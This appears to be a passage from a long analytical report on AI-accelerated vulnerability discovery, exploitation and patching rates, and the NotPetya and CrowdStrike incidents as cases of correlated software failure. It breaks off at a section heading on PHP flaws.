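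Cornelißen quotes a VulnCheck researcher who attributes "a majority" of the growth to AI-assisted searching. Little of the growth comes directly from Anthropic, which VulnCheck credits with 442 records up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest comes from many researchers and companies with their own AI tools. Google's staff, for example, reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws.

These totals measure how many flaws people publish, which is a poor guide to how many exist. A flaw published in October may have been in the code for years. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, estimates that at least 4,000 records in 2025 did not describe a separate flaw. Reporting habits also affect the totals. According to Epoch AI, Linux's developers gained the right to issue records in February 2024 and then issued thousands for routine bug fixes. The totals also omit some known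 flaws. Maintainers had patched 629 of Anthropic's findings by November, but only 230 findings had CVE records.

Sources disagree about whether flaws have become less severe as their number has grown. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, reports that the share of critical flaws has roughly halved. In Epoch AI's figures, critical flaws made up 8.3% of records in 2025 and 8.9% in October and November 2026, while the share in the next category, high severity, grew from 33% to 39%. The two sources may differ because several organisations can score the same flaw, and Epoch AI prefers the score of whoever issued the record.

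### Published flaws and attacks

More published flaws do not necessarily lead to more attacks. The flaws were already in the software before they were published, and a patch usually arrives at about the same time. Attackers also need only a few good exploits, and they concentrate on widely used software.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a VulnCheck analysis, found that published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. The 495 newly exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the number published, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI, or 1.3%, so these flaws were about as likely to be exploited as others. Garrity cautioned that attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication.

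Carrier Management reported in the summer that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no rise. Cisco Talos titled its third-quarter review "Discovery ≠ Exploitation", according to Hendrix and Faler's list of names for the flood of flaw discoveries.

Later figures are less reassuring. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had gained 1,363 entries in 2026 by mid-November, compared with VulnCheck's own count of 884 for all of 2025. Garrity counted 495 through the end of June, so 868 were added after that.

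| Period | Flaws added to VulnCheck's catalogue | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 884 | 74 |
| January to June 2026 | 495 | 83 |
| July to 13 November 2026 | 868 | about 190 |

If VulnCheck compiled these totals the same way each time, attackers' known use of new flaws more than doubled after June. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% only because the number of published flaws grew just as quickly. Computer owners still face more working attacks, even though the percentage is stable.

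Google's threat researchers keep a much shorter list of exploited flaws, which also grew. They counted 141 from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, which is about two-thirds more per month (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double*).

Exploitation was rising before Mythos Preview existed, so AI does not explain the whole increase. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly published flaws of high or critical severity that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. In the last quarter of 2025, nearly 40% of the break-ins that Cisco Talos investigated began with an attack on an internet-facing program.

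Attackers in 2026 mostly used flaws that were already public. Garrity found that 23% of exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. The Google researchers suggest that attackers find it easier to have AI compare a patched program with the old version, or read the announcement and any demonstration code, than to search for zero-days.

For example, an AI agent from Hacktron AI, working for the defence, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human help. Attackers learned where to look from the announcement. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more had joined within a week. So far AI has mainly shortened the time owners have to deal with publicly known flaws, whereas Geer's best argument in 2004 was about flaws that only an attacker knows.

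### How often two searchers find the same flaw

An owner's search protects against attackers only to the extent that both find the same flaws. The test that Mitchell reported in November 2026 is the most direct evidence of how much their findings overlap. Echo, a security company, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the same versions of three widely used open-source packages. Two were Java libraries, and the third was a JavaScript package with more than 350 million downloads a month. All three models used the same search software, and Echo checked their findings in the same way.

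The models reported 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and flaws that no input could reach, which left 121. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

The three models made 143 detections of the 121 flaws, or about 48 per model, and the average pair of models shared about eight. By a rough calculation, an owner who uses one of the models would find about 16% of the flaws that an attacker finds with another. An owner who uses two would find about 30% of the flaws that the third finds.

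The same counts can be used to estimate roughly how many flaws nobody found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if one model finds 16% of another's flaws, it has probably found about 16% of all the flaws that this kind of search could find. That model found 48 flaws, so the total is about 300, and the three models together missed more than half. The true total is probably higher, because some flaws are easier to find than others, which increases the overlap between models and lowers the estimate.

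The 16% figure is tentative because it comes from only three packages and some of the difference between models may be chance. A language model can return different lists when it searches the same code twice. Many of the flaws were also minor. The models rated 45% of them high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after Echo's checks. That leaves about 31 serious flaws, and nobody knows whether the models agreed more often on those.

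Echo also has an interest in the result. Its co-founder Eylam Milner concluded that companies must still check findings, test patches and deliver fixes across thousands of components, work that security companies sell.

Still, the result is in line with studies from before AI. The RAND study that timed how long exploits take to build also estimated that outsiders discover and publish about 6% of the flaws that somebody is keeping secret each year. In 2017, Schneier and two co-authors found that 15% to 20% of flaws in browsers and Android phones had a second, independent discoverer within a year.

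Even when any two searchers find few of the same flaws, a larger group can still be likely to find a given flaw. If each searcher independently has a 16% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 58% with five searchers and 83% with ten. VulnCheck estimated that Anthropic's backlog of flaws found but not yet reported would take about 2.4 years to clear at the pace of the programme's early months, and expected other people with AI tools, perhaps including attackers, to find many of the same flaws in that time.

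Shared software attracts the most people searching for flaws, both attackers and defenders. Its owner can also search it cheaply, since Echo's three searches cost about $22, $30 and $303. Running all three models costs little more than running the most expensive one, and most of the remaining expense is checking and fixing what they find.

### How soon attackers strike

Published figures for the time from disclosure to attack range from a day to nearly three months. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, told Bloomberg that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw had dropped from 72 hours to 24. CrowdStrike, a security software company, found that when demonstration exploit code was public, 88% of attacks began within 48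 hours of the code's release.

CrowdStrike timed attacks from a later event, the release of working exploit code, so its figure should be shorter than Garrity's. Garrity's median includes flaws that attackers first exploited long after publication. That median would have fallen somewhat even if attackers were no faster, because a surge of new flaws lowers the average age of the flaws available to attackers. The number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication, about 200 in the half-year, had hardly changed since 2024. The most reliable conclusion is that once working exploit code is public, owners have about two days before attacks begin.

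### How soon owners patch

Organisations are taking longer to patch vulnerabilities. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) summarises Verizon's annual report on data breaches, for which Tenable, a security company, supplied data. Attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, more than by any other method, and the median time to patch rose from 32 days. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* gives the new median as 43 days. It adds that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier.

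If a system takes 43 days to patch and an exploit takes one day to develop, the exposure window, T − δ/m, is 42 days. If attackers needed 20 days, as they might have before AI, the window would still be 23 days. AI has therefore lengthened the window, but the median owner would be exposed even without it. Only much faster patching would close the window. Cornelißen reports that in June the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to repair the most dangerous kinds of flaw within three days. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

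Project Glasswing offers an unusually clear record of the stage when patches are written, before owners can install them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the programme's figures for 22 May, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* gives the number of patches on that date. Garrity gives the number of candidates. Anthropic's own dashboard reports the same measures for 2 November.

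| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three a day. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* models this kind of growing backlog. The table somewhat overstates the problem, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, and some will be false alarms. Even so, SecurityPal (2026) reports that severe flaws took about two weeks to patch on average and that several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

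In October, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began asking people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help fix them, and accepting only serious ones in private. More than 90% of recent reports had been graded below serious. Developers of the Linux kernel called themselves "completely overwhelmed" as the number of recorded flaws approached 2,000 per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

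### Whether the flood has peaked

Linux 7.4 had taken in a record 19,671 changes, Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reported at the start of November. A week or so later Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into its kernel, passed on a claim by the lead developer of BPF, one part of the kernel, that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports. "I think most other areas haven't reached that point yet," he wrote, but he thought the situation might be starting to improve. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes his message and reports that another kernel developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, was giving up some of his reviewing because of the volume of AI-generated code.

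Torvalds's hope is plausible in theory, since discoveries in the backlog model slow once the pool of undiscovered flaws shrinks. The wider figures offer some support, as growth in new records nearly stopped in November. Epoch AI counted 9,756 new records in July, 12,252 in August, 14,922 in September, 17,001 in October and 17,223 in November. But the first five days of December brought 3,291 records, a faster daily rate than November's. A single subsystem and one flat month are weak evidence of a peak, and a more capable model could restart the growth by finding flaws that current models miss.

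### Patches written by AI

If maintainers are the bottleneck, AI might write the patches as well. Keith Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password and his colleagues tested this in a 2026 study called FLAWED (fix-like artifacts with embedded defects). Bressers (2026) interviewed him about it in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

Hoodlet's group began on 20 May with six real vulnerabilities in open-source software. They chose flaws with an average severity above nine out of ten because defenders would be tempted to hand such flaws to an AI in a hurry. Each was less than two months old, whereas earlier studies had often used flaws six to eighteen months old, whose fixes a model may have seen in training. The group also had to consider that a model might look up the project's own fix.

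About half of the AI-written patches did not work. The sample was only six flaws, and the group picked severe ones, so the rate for ordinary flaws could be quite different. Newer models have also appeared since May. A patch that looks right but leaves the flaw in place may do more harm than no patch, because the owner stops worrying about the flaw. If half of all patches fail and reviewers catch most of the failures, AI still saves maintainers time on the first draft, but people have to check the patches.

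### The advantage for defenders of shared code

Popular software attracts attackers because one search for flaws can expose many targets, but one search by its maintainers can also protect many users. If 1,000 firms run the same library, a single search and a single set of fixes can serve them all, while 1,000 different libraries would need 1,000 searches. Josh Aas makes the optimistic case in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), published by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). ISRG is the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites.

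Aas notes that any program has a finite number of flaws, so every fix leaves one fewer for attackers. Attackers and defenders can buy similar AI, but defenders can search first and remove what they find. He guesses that projects with the means and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026. His example is Firefox, which has long had fewer people looking for flaws than Chrome, a gap that AI is closing. Garrity also expects AI to help defenders more than attackers.

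Aas calls the 95% a guess, and it looks optimistic for any project that relies on one model, since three models together found perhaps 40% of the flaws in Echo's packages. Repeated searches with better models would raise this figure, but nobody can tell when a search is complete. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, borrows a comparison with fishing in a murky lake to explain that when a search stops finding flaws, there may be none left, or finding the rest may take a different method.

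Saxe adds that many flaws can't be seen in the code alone. For example, a hospital may allow only certain doctors to see a record, and if nobody wrote that rule down, no AI can discover that the program breaks it. Even a mathematical proof that a program is safe holds only under its stated assumptions. He also notes that attackers can do a great deal of damage without any flaw, by persuading people to hand over their passwords. Still, he thinks defenders could now make it quite expensive for attackers to find and exploit a flaw first, especially in widely used code.

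A fix in shared code protects users only once they install it. Anthropic cautions that its own figure of 629 patched flaws does not mean users have the new versions. With a median of 43 days to patch, about half of the affected organisations are still vulnerable six weeks after a fix appears, and AI lets attackers work out the flaw from the fix within days. A shared library makes this worse in one respect, because every attacker learns of the flaw on the same day and can target the same large group of organisations that are slow to patch. Critical flaws in the programming language PHP caused a scramble of this kind in October 2026.

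Aas accepts much of this. He expects the vast majority of projects that cannot or will not search their code with AI to become "extremely vulnerable", and notes that some have no way to get updates to their users in a reasonable time. Others can search their own code but not their dependencies' code.

Fixes are much easier to install for some software than for others. Chrome updates itself, so most of its users receive a fix for 433 flaws without doing anything, and its maintainers' head start protects them. A fix to a library inside thousands of other products reaches users only after each supplier rebuilds its product and each customer installs the result. AI therefore helps the defenders of shared code most where one supplier both finds the flaws and controls the updates. With automatic updates, however, owners no longer test an update before it runs.

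## The NotPetya attack and the CrowdStrike outage

In June 2017 hackers from Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that wrecked computers at companies around the world. They did it through a backdoor, a secret way in, that they had hidden in updates to Ukrainian tax software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, owners had let updates install automatically because they trusted the supplier.

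The computers that NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage disabled all ran Windows, but the great majority of the world's Windows computers were unharmed. The shared platform therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the two disasters, which people often cite as proof that software monoculture is dangerous.

### How NotPetya spread

The tax program was M.E.Doc, made by a Ukrainian firm called Intellect Service. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) reports that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it. The attackers apparently stole an employee's password, got into a server that nobody had updated for four years, and added their backdoor to the company's updates. On 27 June 2017 they used the backdoor to release NotPetya inside the networks of M.E.Doc's customers.

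From there NotPetya spread in two ways. The first used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for about five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit in April 2017, after Microsoft had released a patch for newer versions of Windows. In May the WannaCry worm used the same exploit to infect up to 10,000 computers an hour, so owners had received both a patch and a warning before NotPetya spread in June.

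NotPetya spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows file sharing and by using Mimikatz, a tool that a French programmer had written to show that Windows kept recoverable passwords in memory. Patching the flaw does not stop an intruder who logs in with a valid password. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that NotPetya could infect one unpatched computer, collect passwords there and use them to enter patched ones.

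The Danish shipping company Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, ran M.E.Doc in Odessa. Its technology chief, Adam Banks, later told a conference that Maersk had patched the file-sharing flaw, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019). But the day before the attack, an administrator had taken an inventory of the M.E.Doc server while logged in to an account with rights over the whole Windows network. NotPetya stole that login and infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers in seven minutes. If it started from one machine, the number of infected machines doubled every 26 seconds on average. Slammer doubled three times as fast, but even NotPetya spread too fast for anyone to respond. Banks guessed that it would have reached only 400 to 500 machines if nobody had held permanent administrator rights.

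Steinberg and his co-authors are more critical of Maersk. Some of its servers ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and its IT executives had warned about poor patching and a network with too few internal barriers. Maersk had budgeted for a security redesign but never carried it out, because the work did not count towards the executives' pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* (2019) reports that Banks maintained Maersk was "not unusually weak". Both accounts can be true if many large companies had similar weaknesses.

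NotPetya left only eight of Maersk's 3,492 computers in Copenhagen working, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). The attack paralysed 17 of the company's 76 ports and took down its booking system, so employees took orders through WhatsApp and Gmail and kept records on paper. Port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance, and Banks says 95% of containers still arrived on time.

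NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had not kept the codes needed to restore the data. Microsoft broke the encryption, but only one machine at a time, so Maersk rebuilt its systems instead.

### What NotPetya cost

Published loss figures differ widely because they cover different costs. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* gives the company's total losses. Merck (2017), the American drug company, reported its losses piecemeal in quarterly results.

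| Victim | Loss | What the figure covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | $250–300 million | Lost revenue, IT repairs and extra operating costs, among others | Maersk's annual report |
| Maersk | $350 million | Lost revenue only | Talk by Banks in 2019, in Computer Weekly |
| Maersk | $700 million | Attack and recovery, without lost revenue | Talk by Banks in 2025, in Infosecurity Magazine |
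| Merck | $670 million | Lost sales, production and clean-up in 2017 | Crosignani and colleagues, from company filings and news reports |
| Merck | $870 million | Not itemised | Steinberg and colleagues, from an insurance brokers' association |
| All victims | $10 billion | Not itemised | White House assessment, in Steinberg and colleagues |

The annual report is the best source for Maersk's loss, because a listed company is accountable to its shareholders for what it publishes. But Maersk had a reason to understate the loss, and some of its staff reportedly thought the figure was "low-balled". Banks's two figures add up to more than $1 billion, about four times the annual report's figure, but he gave them in talks years later, and they may include improvements Maersk would have paid for anyway.

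Merck's results show how hard it is to isolate the effect of an attack. The company had to borrow a cancer-preventing vaccine from a US government stockpile, both because the attack had stopped production for a time and because demand was higher than Merck expected. The borrowing lowered third-quarter sales by about $240 million. By the end of the year, Merck had replaced part of the vaccine and put the net effect at $125 million, along with $260 million in other lost sales. If the $670 million total includes both, about $285 million remains for production and clean-up costs. Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

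The $10 billion total is the most quoted of these figures but the least well supported. It became public when Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed it to the journalist Andy Greenberg. The White House never published a method or a list of victims, so the figure shows only the rough scale of the damage.

### How the losses reached other firms

Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Federal Reserve Board, measured how much NotPetya cost firms that it never infected. They identified eight listed companies that the attack hit, including Maersk, Merck and the delivery company FedEx, which together reported losses of $1.8 billion. Using a database of business relationships, they found 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight. They compared each of these firms with others of similar size in the same industry and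 country, before and after the attack.

The customers' annual operating profit fell by 1.3 percentage points of total assets relative to the comparison firms, about a quarter of the typical firm's profit. Crosignani and colleagues estimate the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the eight companies' own losses. The attack had no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

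The losses fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. Those with one to four suppliers in the affected company's industry lost 2.9 percentage points, while those with five or more showed no loss. Customers got through the disruption without cutting jobs or investment. They drew down cash and borrowed more from banks, at slightly higher interest rates. Within six months they had signed up 13 to 15% more new suppliers in the affected industries than comparable firms had. In 2018 they were also more likely to drop the affected supplier.

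The direction of the effect is more certain than the $7.3 billion estimate. A rough calculation from the published margin of error gives a range from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. The first version of the Crosignani study estimated $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*), and a revision the next year halved that. The study was published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023. Maersk's customers may also have lost sales to rivals in the comparison group, in which case the gap between the two groups would overstate the loss to the economy as a whole. But the study leaves out Ukrainian firms, which suffered most.

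The customers' alternative suppliers probably ran Windows too, but they kept working because most of them did not have the Ukrainian tax software through which NotPetya had entered. Having several suppliers was therefore enough, even if they all ran the same operating system. It would not have been enough if the attackers had found a way into every Windows network at once.

### What a mixed stack would have changed

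Maersk's recovery depended on its domain controllers, the servers that record every user's account and decide who may use which system. The company had about 150 of them, each with a copy of the same data, so any that failed could be restored from another. Nobody had planned for all of them to fail together. Geer and his co-authors had warned of this weakness in 2003.

All the accounts agree that one of Maersk's domain controllers survived because it had no power, but they differ on where it was. Steinberg et al. place it in Ghana and write that a Ghanaian employee carried the data to Nigeria, where a colleague took it on to Britain by plane. Two Maersk executives place it in Lagos. Banks recalled that the company jet collected the hard drive there, and Andy Powell, the head of information security, also named Lagos in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the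 company changed*. The executives are the better source for the location, since the Ghana version relies largely on Greenberg's reporting in *Wired*. Powell said "We were lucky," and Banks estimated that the drive saved up to four weeks.

Diversity also helped Maersk. NotPetya did not infect its Linux machines, mainframes or storage network, so most of its backups survived, but the index of those backups was on an infected Windows server.

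Domain controllers on a second operating system would probably have preserved a copy without relying on luck. A copy on a disconnected disk would have done the same for far less money, which is the lesson both executives drew. Running a mix of operating systems on the office PCs would have helped less. If half of Maersk's computers had run another system and NotPetya had spread as the worm equation predicts, it would have taken about 13 minutes to spread instead of seven, but Maersk took at least two hours to disconnect its network. Half the PCs would have survived, but a port needs its booking, gate and crane systems to work together, so the ports might still have stopped.

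Uniformity also made the recovery faster. Maersk prepared a single clean set-up for its PCs, and sales and support staff learned to install it from USB sticks while the specialists worked on harder problems. The company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, although the full recovery took two to three months. With several operating systems, Maersk would have needed several set-ups and more specialists.

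Barriers inside a network seem to have mattered more than variety in software. The advertising group WPP lost about $15 million, and Crosignani and colleagues note that its systems were not fully integrated. Maersk lost about 12 times as much relative to its total assets. The comparison is imperfect because an advertising agency can work without its computers for longer than a container port can. Maersk later installed software that automatically disconnects suspicious machines. Banks said that when Bad Rabbit, a variant of NotPetya, infected an employee's computer in Russia, it reached no other machine.

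### The update that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an intruder. It includes a program called a sensor, part of which runs in the Windows kernel, where it can see and block almost anything that happens on the computer. But an error in the kernel stops the whole machine, whereas an error in an ordinary program stops only that program.

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It released new versions of the sensor, each of which went through Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions it sent out small files of detection rules, so that customers could recognise new kinds of attack within hours. Because the rules are data, not programs, the files did not go through certification.

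CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule for detecting misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this type allowed each rule to examine 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

The mismatch did no harm for five months, because every rule in use had a wildcard in the 21st position. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read that entry. CrowdStrike's 12 automated tests for this type of rule also used the wildcard, so they could not reveal the problem. The program that checks new rules was written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs, as the definition specified.

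On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released two new rules of this type, and one of them had a real value in the 21st position. When Windows next reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read an entry that did not exist, picked up a meaningless memory address and crashed Windows. The sensor loads early in the start-up process to catch malicious programs, so many machines crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concluded that attackers could not have used the error to take control of a computer.

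Two simple checks would have prevented the crash. Comparing the two numbers would have exposed the error before CrowdStrike released the sensor, and checking the list's length would have stopped the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Releasing the file to a small group first would have limited the damage, but CrowdStrike sent it to all its customers' Windows sensors at once. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which was too late for machines that could no longer start.

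Technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. They started each one in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and deleted the faulty file, according to GeekWire. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key. Microsoft released a USB tool to speed up the work, but it required administrator rights, as SecurityWeek reported. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again.

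### Who suffered, and how much

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, fewer than 1% of the total. It attributed the large effect to CrowdStrike's customers being businesses that run many critical services. TechTarget listed airlines, healthcare organisations and government agencies among those affected. In Gorman's simulations, a flaw similarly did more damage when the best-connected nodes had it. The CrowdStrike case was more extreme, and the nodes were businesses that many others depended on rather than network hubs. The legal limit on operating systems' market share that Geer and his co-authors had proposed would not have covered a product on under 1% of Windows machines.

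The most widely quoted loss estimate came from Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages. Within a week it put the direct losses of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and it expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of that. The estimate came from a model, not company accounts, and it omitted smaller firms and all companies outside the United States.

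Delta Air Lines told US regulators that the outage cost it about $380 million in revenue and $170 million in expenses, after it cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days. Together, these losses equal nearly two-thirds of the $860 million that Parametrix estimated for all the airlines in the group, so either Parametrix's figure was too low or Delta bore most of the loss.

The second explanation is at least partly right, because airlines fared very differently. Southwest and Alaska did not use CrowdStrike and flew almost normally. American and United used it and recovered within a few days. Delta took longest, mainly because the system that matches crews to flights could not catch up with the changes. Microsoft's lawyers suggested that Delta had failed to modernise its computers, and Delta replied that it had spent billions on them. Both companies were preparing for a lawsuit, so neither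 explanation is neutral.

The airlines differed in two ways that affected passengers. Some kept flying while others could not because they had not all chosen the same security supplier, the benefit that the four-platform example predicts. But American and Delta had the same supplier and received the same faulty file, and they differed in how quickly they could resume work. A survey of market shares would have shown only the first difference.

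### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike fixed the specific error quickly. By 27 July 2024 it was using a tool that compares the number of inputs a rule type defines with the number the code provides, and the tool found no other mismatches. CrowdStrike also added the missing check on the length of the list of inputs, tests that don't use wildcards, and a requirement to test every new rule before release. New rules now go to a small group of computers first and then to successively larger groups, and customers can choose when and where they receive them. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

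Removing security software from the kernel was a harder problem, and CrowdStrike could not solve it alone. The company wrote in August 2024 that significant work remained before a strong security product could run on Windows without a kernel driver. Apple had already moved most third-party software out of its kernel. Microsoft told the *Wall Street Journal* that it could not do the same, because in 2009 it had promised the European Commission that it would give rival security companies the same access to Windows as its own products had. Geer and his co-authors had wanted Microsoft to open up its interfaces so that customers could leave Windows more easily. The promise to the Commission opened some of those interfaces and preserved competition in security software, but it also let a competitor's mistake crash Windows.

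In November 2024 Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative. One result, which reached Windows 11 users in 2025, lets Microsoft send a repair to a computer that cannot start, so a technician does not have to visit it. Microsoft also required the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually. In July 2025 it gave some of them a trial version of a system that lets their products run outside the kernel.

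Once a security product runs outside the kernel, an error in it should no longer crash the whole machine. But rival products would then share another dependency, a Microsoft interface, and a fault in that interface could disable them all at once.

### The two cases and the four links

The four links of the monoculture argument held in both cases, but not always in the way the argument describes. The victims had something narrower in common than Windows. Most of NotPetya's victims had M.E.Doc somewhere in their networks, and CrowdStrike's ran the same security product. High privilege made these modest components dangerous. The backdoor in M.E.Doc would have endangered far fewer of Maersk's machines without the administrator's login, and CrowdStrike's error would have stopped only one program if the software had run outside the kernel.

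NotPetya depended on someone finding a flaw, while the CrowdStrike outage did not. A well-funded intelligence agency had found the file-sharing flaw that NotPetya used, and the attackers got the exploit, EternalBlue, through a leak. In CrowdStrike's case, one file listed 21 inputs and another provided 20, and an ordinary rule set off the mismatch without anyone looking for it. An automated AI review might well have noticed that mismatch. AI also makes it cheaper to find flaws like the one behind EternalBlue, so an attacker no longer has to wait for a leak.

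The exposure window measures the danger of patching too late, but in both cases the damage came through the channel that normally delivers patches, so updating promptly increased the risk. A business that put off its M.E.Doc updates avoided the backdoor, and a computer that was switched off during CrowdStrike's 78 minutes escaped the crash. Faster attacks now push owners towards automatic updates, which give them less chance to catch a bad one. Faster attacks also push suppliers to release updates more quickly, since a gradual release leaves the last customers unprotected for longer.

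The damage also spread differently. NotPetya copied itself from machine to machine inside each company, so barriers in the network could contain it. The CrowdStrike file went directly from the supplier to every machine, so no internal barrier would have stopped it. Both incidents also disrupted people outside the affected companies whose own computers had no flaw, such as truckers waiting at a Maersk terminal and passengers waiting for a Delta flight.

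Recovery took longer after NotPetya mainly because its makers had set out to destroy data. Maersk needed two to three months. CrowdStrike's error left data intact, the company knew the remedy within hours, and nearly all the machines were working again in ten days. Attackers could also combine the two methods by taking over the update system of a company like CrowdStrike and sending a destructive program straight into the kernel of millions of important computers. M.E.Doc's makers had far fewer resources to protect their updates than a large security company has, but the attack on them shows that hijacking a vendor's updates works.

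### What the cases cannot show

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage are good evidence of how correlated failures happen, because investigators could trace each step. They also refute some general claims by showing, for example, that a patched network can still go down within minutes and that a product on 1% of Windows computers can ground an airline. But they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen, because people remember them for how badly they turned out. CrowdStrike had released several earlier rules of the same type without trouble, and suppliers send out huge numbers of updates that nobody has reason to write about.

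If we count two such disasters from 2015 to 2024 and assume that they strike at random and at a constant rate, the best estimate is one every five years. But with only two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from one in about 40 years to two every three years. Including WannaCry, which caused about $4 billion in losses, would raise the count to three. If AI is changing the rate, the past decade is an even weaker guide to the next.

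A fairer sample would select widely shared flaws regardless of their consequences. One such flaw, Heartbleed, had been in OpenSSL for two years when a patch came out in April 2014. A team led by Zakir Durumeric scanned the internet in the following weeks and estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular secure websites had been vulnerable. About 11% of the top million sites were still vulnerable after two days, and about 3% after two months. Thieves used the flaw to take 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency and reportedly the records of 4.5 million patients from an American hospital chain. These thefts were serious, but systems did not all fail at once, although Heartbleed affected a much larger share of its population than CrowdStrike's error did. The flaw let outsiders read a server's memory but gave them no direct way to take it over or shut it down.

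That explanation does not work for Log4Shell, a flaw found in late 2021 in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to log their activity. Log4Shell let an attacker take control of a computer, and Log4j was inside many products whose owners did not know they had it. Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called it the most serious flaw she had seen in her career. Seven months later, a US government review board reported that attackers had exploited it less than many experts had predicted. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure using it. The burden was mostly labour, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

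Several things may have kept Log4Shell from becoming another NotPetya. Defenders around the world dropped other work to patch it over the Christmas holidays. Criminals often preferred to use it quietly, for instance to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, and a worm would have drawn attention. Attackers also had to work out how to reach the flaw separately in each product. This last protection depended on skilled labour being expensive, and AI is lowering that cost, as the PaperCut campaign showed in 2026.

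## The PHP and Java flaws and the outages of autumn 2026

In October 2026 the PHP project patched two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a web server, much as Log4Shell had in 2021. Researchers had used AI to find them. The flaws could have led to simultaneous break-ins on a huge scale, but only a few break-ins are known to have happened. Three weeks later, in November, large systems failed within days of one another, disrupting e-mail, flights, payroll and banking. Bank executives and a US senator blamed the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, but it is disputed whether anything connected the outages.

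### Flaws beneath most of the web

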